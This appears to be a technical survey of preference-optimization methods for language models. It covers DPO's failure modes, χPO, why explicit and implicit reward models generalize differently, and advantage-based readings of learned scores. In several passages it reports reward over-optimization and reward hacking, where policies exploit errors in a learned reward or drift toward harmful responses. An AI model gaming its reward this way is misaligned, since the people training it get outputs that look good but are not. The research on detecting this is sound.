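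| Policy | Ordinary | Rare good | Rare bad | Common bad | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

DPO over-optimizes a mistaken reward and so takes probability away from every response in the dataset, including the ordinary one. χPO makes the same mistake about the reward but moves less probability to the rare bad response. Exact RLHF with the same mistaken reward and a KL penalty would end at the DPO policy in the table. The failure in this example therefore comes from the KL penalty and the missing data, and it occurs in both formulations.

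Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. Its shortfall against a policy π′ shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average of π′/π_ref over the responses of π′. The policy that always gives the ordinary response has C = 2, so a few dangerous rare responses don't weaken the guarantee. The proof requires realizability, bounded implicit rewards and a suitable β. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO can fail on examples like this one. This is a worst-case result, so it is consistent with Razin's refusal experiment, in which that term did help.

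Their experiment used a one-billion-parameter model and the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as judge.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the difference is not significant. χPO helps by limiting the damage from a poor choice of β or too much training. It still lost quality over four epochs at the larger β. For any given β, it also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so part of its advantage comes from stronger regularization.

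Huang and colleagues used both formulations to develop the method. They chose the penalty in the reward formulation, where the chi-squared divergence measures how far from the data a reward estimate can be trusted. They then used DPO's substitution to turn the result into a loss on the policy.

### Whether the formulation hid the failures

If the policy formulation hid these failures, DPO users should have lacked the measurements that revealed them, and RLHF users should have had them.

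| Failure | Reported | Revealing measurement | Available in an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses become less likely | February 2024 | Log probability or implicit reward of preferred responses | Yes |
| Probability moves to harmful responses | October 2024 | Refusal rate in newly written responses | No |
| Over-optimization in RLHF | Measured October 2022 | Gold score against KL divergence | No |
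| Over-optimization in DPO | Raised May 2023, measured June 2024 | Judged win rate against KL divergence | No |

The fall in the likelihood of preferred responses was easy to see. The original DPO code computed the implicit rewards of both responses, and *From r to Q* mentions that people often measured the average during training. Pal's report came nine months after the DPO paper, but few people used DPO for the first several of those months.

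The mathematics was also public, since the expression ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l follows in one line from the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. Their annotation may have discouraged readers from deriving it, because it labels one term "increase likelihood of y_w" and the other "decrease likelihood of y_l". Each label is right for its term alone, but the sum can lower both probabilities. Lambert describes the gradient in the same way in the 2026 lecture, then warns separately that the preferred response can lose probability and shows this happening in a run with a one-billion-parameter Olmo model. The wording of the original paper is therefore a more plausible explanation than the formulation for why this failure was hard to see.

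The log of a DPO run omits response A, the one that gains probability. Researchers can see it only in fresh samples from the policy, which PPO produces at every step and DPO doesn't need. The models wrote the responses in Razin's pairs themselves, but they did so before training, so the pairs couldn't reveal the later shift toward compliance. This problem comes from training offline, which saves compute. A developer could fix it while keeping the DPO loss by sampling from the policy every few hundred steps.

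Rewriting DPO's loss as a ranking problem helped Cho notice a weakness. In this version, described in *Continued musing on DPO*, the preferred response must beat the rejected one by a margin taken from the reference model. That margin is negative when the reference model favors the wrong response, a problem on which Yang and colleagues later based a theorem. Cho also argued that DPO barely learns when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. That is true of the post's simplified loss, which is zero at the start, but DPO's own loss starts at 0.69 and gives every pair a weight of one half.

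RLHF has hidden over-optimization at least as well as DPO has. Its most prominent curve, the reward model's score, keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall, and Gao and colleagues could show the fall only by building an artificial ground truth. Their measurements came three years after Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models. Equivalent measurements for DPO came in a 2024 study, 13 months after the method was introduced, and its inventors had already asked in the original paper whether a slight late decline in their win rates was over-optimization. But they could ask this because RLHF researchers had already named the problem, and the 2024 study took its curve from Gao's work.

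The policy formulation removes one useful comparison. Gao's plots show a proxy reward against the KL divergence. In DPO the natural proxy is the implicit reward, but its average over the policy's own responses is exactly β KL(π‖π_ref), so the plot would be the same straight line for a good policy and a bad one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues therefore say that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for direct methods, and they needed an outside judge to find the decline. An RLHF team also needs an outside judge to detect over-optimization, but it can then score the same responses with its reward model and see which ones the model scores too highly.

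## Why explicit and implicit reward models generalize differently

Explicit and implicit reward models can differ in how accurately they rank new responses even when they start from the same network and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss, and researchers disagree about why.

### Two ways to get a score from one network

The larger part of a language model, the backbone, turns the text so far into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A final matrix turns the hidden state into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

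An explicit reward model keeps the backbone but replaces the matrix with a single vector u, called a linear head. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden state after the last token of the response. An implicit reward model keeps the matrix and adds up one term per token:

r(x, y) = β Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)).

This sum equals β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The implicit score depends on how likely each token was at its position, while the explicit score depends on a summary of the finished text. Only the implicit model can write responses as well as score them.

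Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of model on one of three preference datasets, starting from two Gemma models and Mistral 7B. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On datasets from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of runs. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average across these shifts, and 7% lower at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the model that wrote the responses changed.

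These differences affected the policies trained with each scorer. Lin and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, then ran two more rounds in which a scorer labeled responses to new prompts. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the first DPO stage. The additional rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit scorer and 11.1% with the implicit one.

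*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, reports a wider gap. An implicit model taken from Tülu 3's eight-billion-parameter DPO checkpoint ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Several explicit models of similar size scored between 62% and 70%. The models' developers used different training data, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gap comes from the type of model.

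### Why an extra step that adds no information might help

Processing data can't add information about its source (the data processing inequality), so a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it. Fresh samples from the policy don't add human judgments either, because the reward model labels them. Yet fitting a reward model first usually produces better policies than training offline on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues proved that this extra step changes nothing under certain conditions, and ran experiments to find out why it helps in practice.

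They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. To rule out differences between optimizers, they used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters in both the offline and online arms. The offline arm trained on about 93,000 human comparisons. For the online arm, they fitted an explicit reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and made a preference pair from the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. They drew these samples in one batch rather than continuously, which saved compute and kept the two arms more alike.

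The online policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the offline data did. That policy also improved on a training objective computed without GPT-4o, so it had not simply been fitted to GPT-4o's preferences.

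Swamy and colleagues considered five existing or plausible explanations and concluded that none accounts for the whole gap.

| Proposed cause of the online advantage | Evidence that it is not the whole cause |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | The labels come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons |
| Offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model | Both arms used the same regularizer, and the gap remained |
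| Redundant samples make the solution easier to compute | Nearly tripling the online arm's training set barely changed its win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the offline policy when one model wrote all the responses |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, which needs its own explanation |

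The first row concerns the conclusion that Tang and colleagues reached by elimination. The argument against it is about information, so a network could still learn more easily from its own samples even when they are redundant. The test in the third row examines one version of that idea by adding prompts.

In the experiment behind the fourth row, the supervised policy wrote all the responses and GPT-4o labeled them. Online training from the supervised policy then only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this, since the reward model was relabeling the same kind of samples. But the result also suggests that part of the original gap came from offline pairs written by other models, which agrees with Tang's finding that offline training works better on responses close to those of the starting policy.

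For the fifth row, the researchers compared three scorers: an explicit model, DPO's implicit reward, and an implicit reward without the reference model. The explicit model predicted held-out human preferences best and DPO's implicit reward worst. The order was the same when each scorer was used to pick the best summary from a large set. Removing the reference model therefore helped, but it left most of the difference between explicit and implicit reward models unexplained.

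### The hypothesis that checking is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues propose that the online advantage comes from a generation–verification gap, meaning a good answer is harder to produce than to recognize. In their maze example, a model can learn which routes are good just from seeing that people prefer routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but it must learn the best direction at every cell to walk the maze itself.

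Under this hypothesis, the rule people use to judge summaries is simpler than the policy that writes summaries they like, and networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Fitting a reward model finds a simple rule, so reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas offline training searches all policies. This can hold even if the families of reward models and policies are the same size, because the difference depends on which members a network learns easily.

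Rewards and policies correspond one to one, but Swamy and colleagues argue that converting between them is easy in only one direction. Getting a reward from a policy only requires summing the log probabilities of the tokens. Getting a policy from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, because each token's probability has to reflect every possible continuation, a difficulty that Shi and colleagues also point to. DPO adjusts the policy's token scores, which are action values in reinforcement learning terms and have to reflect the same continuations. Writing DPO's loss in terms of a reward therefore doesn't make the learning problem easier.

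Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not clearly better.

The hypothesis also predicts that online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an output is as hard as generating one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

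- **Two-word summaries.** They cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to five, which makes generation easier. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. A round of online training then raised the offline policy's win rate by about one point at most.
- **ROUGE-L scoring.** They replaced human preferences with a metric that measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A model that could compute this score would need to know the reference, and could then simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO slightly raised the score, so the policy had not reached the limit.

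Both predictions were correct, which is good evidence for a hypothesis formed after seeing the main result. But each test also changed something else that could explain its result. A two-word summary may leave any method little room to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that had not memorized the references would give poor labels, which would make online training useless regardless of why it usually has an advantage.

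### Models that can check but not generate

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reject the intuition that implicit reward models judge less accurately than explicit ones because they must also generate text, which is hard. The team includes Yong Lin, who led the 2024 comparison.

Their argument starts from the fact that the implicit reward measures a change relative to the reference model, so a response can have a high reward and still be extremely unlikely. They prove that an implicit model can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and δ/β is 5. The trained model can then distinguish every correct answer from every incorrect one,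 yet produce a correct one at most about 148 times in a billion.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard for large networks. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 examples, each with a network of ten points, a valid route and an invalid one. On 200 new examples, the implicit model ranked the routes correctly 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When the researchers asked the implicit model to write a route for each network, it produced no valid routes.

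The zero is not very surprising, because a random ordering of ten points traces a particular cycle about once in 181,000 tries, and even a hundredfold improvement would rarely show up with one attempt per graph. The result still illustrates the theorem, since the model could check cycles without any noticeable ability to generate them. The experiment shows that a large generation–verification gap doesn't necessarily make an implicit model less accurate. It can't rule out a smaller effect in other tasks, because both models were close to perfect, which would make a difference in how fast they learn hard to see.

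### Sensitivity to the choice of words

Razin and colleagues propose instead that implicit models rely more on the particular tokens in a response and less on its meaning. They derived this by working out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of another response. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed training leaves the backbone unchanged.

For an explicit model, the reward of the new response changes in proportion to

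h_new · (h_w − h_l),

where h_w and h_l are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. The reward rises if the new response resembles the preferred one more than the rejected one. Hidden states partly encode meaning, so two responses with no words in common can still be close.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair has a coefficient that is positive if the tokens are identical and can be negative if they differ. It tends to be negative when each token would fit in the other's place, as synonyms often do.

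Suppose a model answers a question with one of four words, "yes", "certainly", "no" and "nope", to which it gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. A small training step that favors "yes" over "no" raises the raw score of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. The log probabilities of the four words then change in the proportions +0.9, −0.1, −1.1 and −0.1. "Certainly" becomes less likely although it means the same as "yes", and its implicit reward stays equal to that of "nope". An explicit model could learn from the same pair that "certainly" is better than "nope", provided that the hidden state for "certainly" is closer to that for "yes".

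Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses and a fixed backbone. An implicit model ranks words it never saw in training no better than chance, however long training lasts. An explicit model eventually gets every pair right that a particular dividing line between the training responses would rank correctly.

They then dropped both assumptions. In a controlled test, they trained four small language models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four fixed phrases for each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original phrases perfectly on new statements. When they switched to phrases with the same meaning but different key words, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. A score this far below chance means training had pushed the new phrases in the wrong direction. The result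 was similar across the models, but the test used only two new phrases for each side, so the exact figure is weak evidence about ordinary text.

A more realistic experiment used reward models trained from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The training data was either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses in some of the test pairs. The table gives average accuracy.

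| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, new pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
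| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but they didn't lose less accuracy when the wording changed. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by about 6.5 points, while translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones. The explicit models were already more accurate on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues explain this by treating those pairs as a mild change of wording, since they share meaning with the training pairs but not exact phrases. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a gap on the original test pairs then supports it as much as a gap on paraphrases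 does.

The mathematical results are clearer. After training on RewardMATH, both kinds of model were almost perfect on new pairs from that set, but the implicit models did no better than chance on RewardBench's mathematics problems. Implicit models trained on chat data did much better on those problems, which suggests that the ones trained on RewardMATH had learned its surface features rather than how to recognize a correct solution.

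Implicit models did as well as explicit models or better when the subject changed, including on code after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this and leave it to future work. Because of this result, it would be wrong to prefer explicit models in every case. The result also differs from those of Lin and colleagues, whose explicit models kept their lead on most new datasets.

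The gap remained when the researchers removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they gave the explicit model an average of the hidden states from the whole response instead of the last one. They also tried a third type of scorer, which prompts the language model to judge whether the response is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It behaved much like the explicit models, scoring 71.4% on new UltraFeedback pairs and 66.7% on paraphrases. Since this scorer also takes its reward from a token probability, the problem seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens.

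### How far the two explanations conflict

Both teams find that models trained from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons can differ in accuracy depending on how they compute the reward. Both attribute the difference to which functions a network learns easily, not to a lack of information in the data.

However, Swamy and colleagues mostly compare policies by the quality of the summaries they write, while Razin and colleagues compare reward models by how well they rank existing responses. A policy can rank responses well but still write poor ones, as the offline policies in Tang's experiments did. Razin and colleagues accept that generation–verification gaps may explain why DPO policies are often worse than RLHF policies, and object only to using them to explain ranking accuracy. But Swamy and colleagues say their hypothesis also accounts for the lower held-out accuracy of implicit reward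 models, so the two papers contradict each other on that point.

Experiments with two-word summaries could help explain why implicit reward models rank responses badly. If the cause is that generating a summary is harder than judging one, implicit models should match explicit models on this task, where the two are about equally easy. If the cause is that implicit models depend on particular tokens, very short summaries should be among their worst cases, provided that the test summaries use words missing from the training pairs. An experimenter could train both kinds of model on two-word summaries that exclude certain words, then compare their accuracy on test summaries with and without those words. Repeating this with long summaries would separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliar wording.

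Explaining differences in policy quality would require a second experiment. It could have an explicit and an implicit scorer label the same fresh samples, train one policy on each set of labels, and check whether the difference in win rate follows the difference in the scorers' accuracy on those samples. The iterative training by Lin and colleagues comes close to this, and there the better scorer produced the better policy. If an online policy still beat an offline one when its scorer was no more accurate than the offline policy's implicit reward, token sensitivity could not be the whole explanation. If token sensitivity does cause the gap of 10 to 12 points, adding paraphrases of every response to the offline data should narrow it.

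### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on the work by Lin and Razin but argue that the log ratio itself is not the problem. They study reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Ordinary implicit models learn only from the total score for a complete response, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the data equally well, and the score for any one step may be meaningless. Their method keeps the log ratio but trains the ratio's running average at every point in the solution to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

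With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the ProcessBench score for locating errors to 39.1, from 27.8 with a DPO-trained scorer. Accuracy at picking the best of several complete solutions rose less, from 25.1% to 28.1%. The weakness of implicit rewards therefore depends partly on what the log ratio is trained to represent. These results don't distinguish between the two earlier explanations, because the new loss also gives the network a target at every token.

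Other work suggests that the generation–verification gap depends on more than the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust gap in controlled experiments with invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. The size of the scorer can matter too. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge brought no further gain to a policy of the same size, while training a 32-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's accuracy by 10%. Swamy's reward models for summaries worked about equally well at every size, perhaps because a short summary is easier to judge than a mathematical answer.

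Online training also has an advantage when the model being trained is itself a checker. *Aletheia* (2026) compares ways of training models to judge computer code, including DPO and GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO was better at picking the best of several programs at every model size compared, though its lead shrank from 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 14 billion. This result doesn't directly contradict Swamy's hypothesis, because these checkers can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and so also have to generate text.

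Designers of new methods have begun to cite these findings as reasons for their choices. *DDO-RM* (2026) fits a reward model first on the grounds that a reward can be simpler to learn than a policy, though it acknowledges that this is not always true. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites the poor generalization of token-level implicit rewards as a reason to look for a more stable signal. Both choices are based on a difference in how networks learn, which the equivalence between rewards and policies gave no reason to expect.

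## Reading a learned score as a reward, an advantage or an action value

The loss that explicit and implicit reward models share doesn't determine what their scores measure. In a task with several steps, an action's score could be a reward, an action value or an advantage, and a developer can do different things with each.

The reward, r, is what an action earns immediately. The action value, Q\*, is that reward plus everything the best policy would earn afterwards. The advantage, A\*, is the action value minus V\*, the most that any policy could earn from the current state. The best action therefore has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. Regret is the negative of the advantage.

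| Reading | Sum over a whole episode, in a task without chance | Is the highest-scoring action always best? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Total return | No, because it may lead to a bad state |
| Action value | Nothing useful, because later rewards count repeatedly | Yes |
| Advantage | Total return minus the value of the starting state | Yes |

Rewards need a further stage of reinforcement learning to produce a policy, but they can stay valid if the environment changes. Action values and advantages give a policy directly, but only for the environment they describe.

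### If people judge by regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose between two clips by the total reward in each, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge by regret instead, meaning how much reward the moves lose compared with the best possible behavior. Suppose an agent on a grid gets a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves toward the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. But each move away wastes one step and requires another to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4, while the first has none.

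To compare the two models, the researchers taught people a delivery game, including its payoffs in dollars, and asked them to choose between clips of a van on a 10×10 grid. On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the regret model had an average test loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. With enough preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often with small samples. Teaching people the game may have favored the regret model, which assumes that people can recognize good play. But the researchers also collected some of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which otherwise led to worse driving than random moves.

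*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when developers assume that people judge clips by partial return, but people judge them by regret. The usual loss sums a learned function over each clip. In this case, that function approximates the advantage, and developers then maximize it as though it were a reward.

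With an exact advantage function, this mistake would not change which policies are optimal. The best available score is zero in every state, so an agent never gains by accepting a low score now for a higher one later. Training also found good policies faster with the learned advantage than with the true reward. The reinforcement learning stage would still be unnecessary, since the agent could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

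But a learned advantage has errors, and some can change the best policy. If a loop of moves has a positive total score, an agent that maximizes the sum of scores will circle forever. In 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds, the two ways of using the score performed differently in 75. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

For language models, the choice of reading often makes no difference. Regret and partial return give the same predictions when two sequences start in the same state, end the task and involve no randomness. Two responses to one prompt meet these conditions if the conversation stops there. But conversations often continue, and developers still treat each reply as a separate one-step task, a decision Knox and colleagues call unexplained. If the score is an advantage, maximizing it one reply at a time is correct. Developers would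 run the same code under either reading, so the formulation changes only the justification for it.

### What comparisons of whole responses leave undetermined

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards a dataset can tell apart. An important case is potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

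r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a complete sequence, the intermediate terms cancel. Using V\* as Φ turns a reward into its advantage.

Given unlimited comparisons with errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, comparing every possible fragment of a sequence determines the reward of every possible step. Comparing only complete sequences determines these rewards only up to shaping, and leaves the rewards of steps the agent can never reach undetermined. Preferences between whole responses therefore don't determine whether a token's score is a reward or an advantage, or how much credit each token deserves. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the search for that policy, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the token scores to find the mistake in a response.

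### A method that follows from the advantage reading

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from regret and remove the separate reward. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its actions varied. The optimal policy then satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s).

A clip's total advantage is therefore α times the sum of the log probabilities of its actions. Putting that sum into the preference model gives a supervised loss for the policy. Leaving out the discount, it is

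L = −log σ(α Σ log π(a⁺ | s⁺) − α Σ log π(a⁻ | s⁻)),

where plus and minus mark the preferred and rejected clips. Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as the special case in which each clip contains one action and both clips begin in the same state. Writing the advantage as a log probability also solves a technical problem. The values of exp(A\*/α) must add up to one in each state, which is hard to enforce in a separate network but automatic for a policy.

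Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. With the robot's state as input and one comparison for every two clips, it beat earlier methods on five. With images as input, it roughly matched a method that learned a reward first, but trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters. They generated these preferences from an expert agent's value estimates, so the data fit the regret assumption by design. Results with 100 or 500 human preferences were mixed. The method scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the reward-based method on one hopping task, but 48.3 against 71.6 on one walking task. They suspect that the walking preferences came from one person following preset rules, which may not reflect regret.

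### A score for every token

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action. *From r to Q* repeats it for a policy that chooses one token at a time, with a KL penalty on each choice. The optimal policy then satisfies

β log(π\*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

where s is the text so far and s′ is the text after adding token a. The right side is the token's advantage. Because of the penalty, V\* is now a soft value: it equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations. An advantage can therefore be positive.

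The responses A, B and C illustrate the three readings. A is the single token u, while B and C start with v. The reference model picks u or v with equal probability, and after v it completes B 60% of the time and C 40%. Their rewards, 0, 1 and 2, arrive at the end of each response. The table uses β = 1.

| Token | Reward | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, which completes A | 0 | 0 | −1.03 |
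| v, which leads to B or C | 0 | 1.52 | 0.50 |
| Second token of B | 1 | 1 | −0.52 |
| Second token of C | 2 | 2 | 0.48 |

The second token of B receives a reward but has a negative advantage, because the policy could have completed C instead. The advantages for each response add up to its implicit reward from earlier (−1.03, −0.03 and 0.97), apart from rounding.

The model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, correspond to action values that include the KL penalty. Adding log 0.5 to the values of u and v gives −0.69 and 0.83, which convert to probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82, exactly as in the target distribution. Every language model has logits, so *From r to Q* concludes that each one is the optimal action-value function for some reward.

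The evidence that DPO learns sensible token scores came from a few examples. In one, the researchers took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a salary negotiation and changed an offer of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. A DPO model's token scores changed clearly at both errors and little elsewhere.

The derivation also gave a new reason to use beam search, an old method that extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most likely ones. Under the action-value reading, searching for text that is likely under a DPO policy is equivalent to searching for text with a high reward. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised win rates for summaries by 10% to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which the researchers interpret as over-optimization of the learned reward.

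### Step scores without step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps find errors and gives reinforcement learning more frequent feedback. Labeling the steps is expensive. A common automatic method samples several completions from each step and counts how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight completions from each, every problem needs 80 extra completions.

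Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this by training an implicit reward model on whole solutions and reading off its score at each step. They show that the sum of the log ratios up to any point satisfies

β log(π(prefix)/π_ref(prefix)) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where r(y) is the implicit reward of the finished response, and the average is over the reference model's continuations of the prefix. For example, after v the ratios π\*/π_ref for B and C are 0.97 and 2.65. Weighting them by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 1.64, which is also the ratio for v itself, 0.82/0.5. The identity holds because the policy's probabilities for all possible continuations add up to one, so it applies whatever loss trained the model.

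The running total is an action value measured from the start of the response, and the change at each step is an advantage. The soft value is an average that gives extra weight to good outcomes. After v, the expected reward under the reference model is 1.4, the best possible reward is 2, and the soft value is 1.52. A larger β would move the soft value toward 1.4, and a smaller one would move it toward 2. The identity only makes the step scores consistent with the model's own score for the finished response, so they will be wrong if that score is wrong for many continuations.

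The researchers trained eight-billion-parameter Llama models on about 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each. Each model then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by other models, judging each solution by its lowest step score. Average accuracy was 50.4% with the DPO loss and 48.4% with a cross-entropy loss, which needs only right or wrong labels. Their version of Math-Shepherd, a method that uses sampled step labels, reached 47.8% and took 38.8 times as much compute as the cross-entropy version. The untrained Llama model's probabilities reached 45.8%, so the gain from training was modest. The test also measures how well the scores rank complete solutions, which a scorer could do well without locating errors correctly.

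Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no improvement, though Yuan and colleagues warn that the labels were noisy and that their training method may not have been the best. A bigger problem for the action-value reading is that the better scorers were worse at solving problems themselves. DPO lowered accuracy on a set of 500 problems from 45.2% to 25.8%, while KTO, which produced the worst scorer, raised it slightly to 46.6%. A policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so a drop this large means the implicit reward no longer matched correctness on the solutions the policy wrote.

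PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses these scores during reinforcement learning. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, and PRIME labels them by checking their final answers. It updates the implicit reward model on these labels and combines the model's token scores with the result of the answer check. It then compares each solution's reward with the average for the others. Unlike a fixed reward model, this one can adapt as the policy changes because it keeps learning from the policy's latest solutions.

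If the token scores agreed exactly with the final result, they would act as potential-based shaping and help the policy learn without changing which policy is best, but errors in the scores remove that guarantee. According to the same survey, adding up imperfect step rewards lets a policy exploit steps with wrongly high scores, so the PURE method uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents that take several actions in an environment, and notes that PRIME works only when the outcome is either success or failure.

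### Tuning a large model with a small one

Emulated fine-tuning approximates a tuned version of a large model without training it. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) treats the change that tuning makes to a small model's log probabilities as an implicit reward and adds it to the log probabilities of a large untuned model. If tuning doubled the probability of a token in the small model, the method doubles it in the large one and then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one.

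Rescaling over whole responses would be exact but impractical, so the method rescales at each token. Mitchell and colleagues note that the advantage reading leads to a similar approximation. Across three model families, combining a large base model with a small tuned one achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large tuned model would give, as judged by GPT-4.

### Exploring beyond the reference model

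Online DPO learns only from responses that its policy produces, so if the reference model rarely gives the best response, the policy may never try it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that even with only two possible responses, online DPO can need more than ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds (about 134,000 at β = 0.01) to come close to the optimum.

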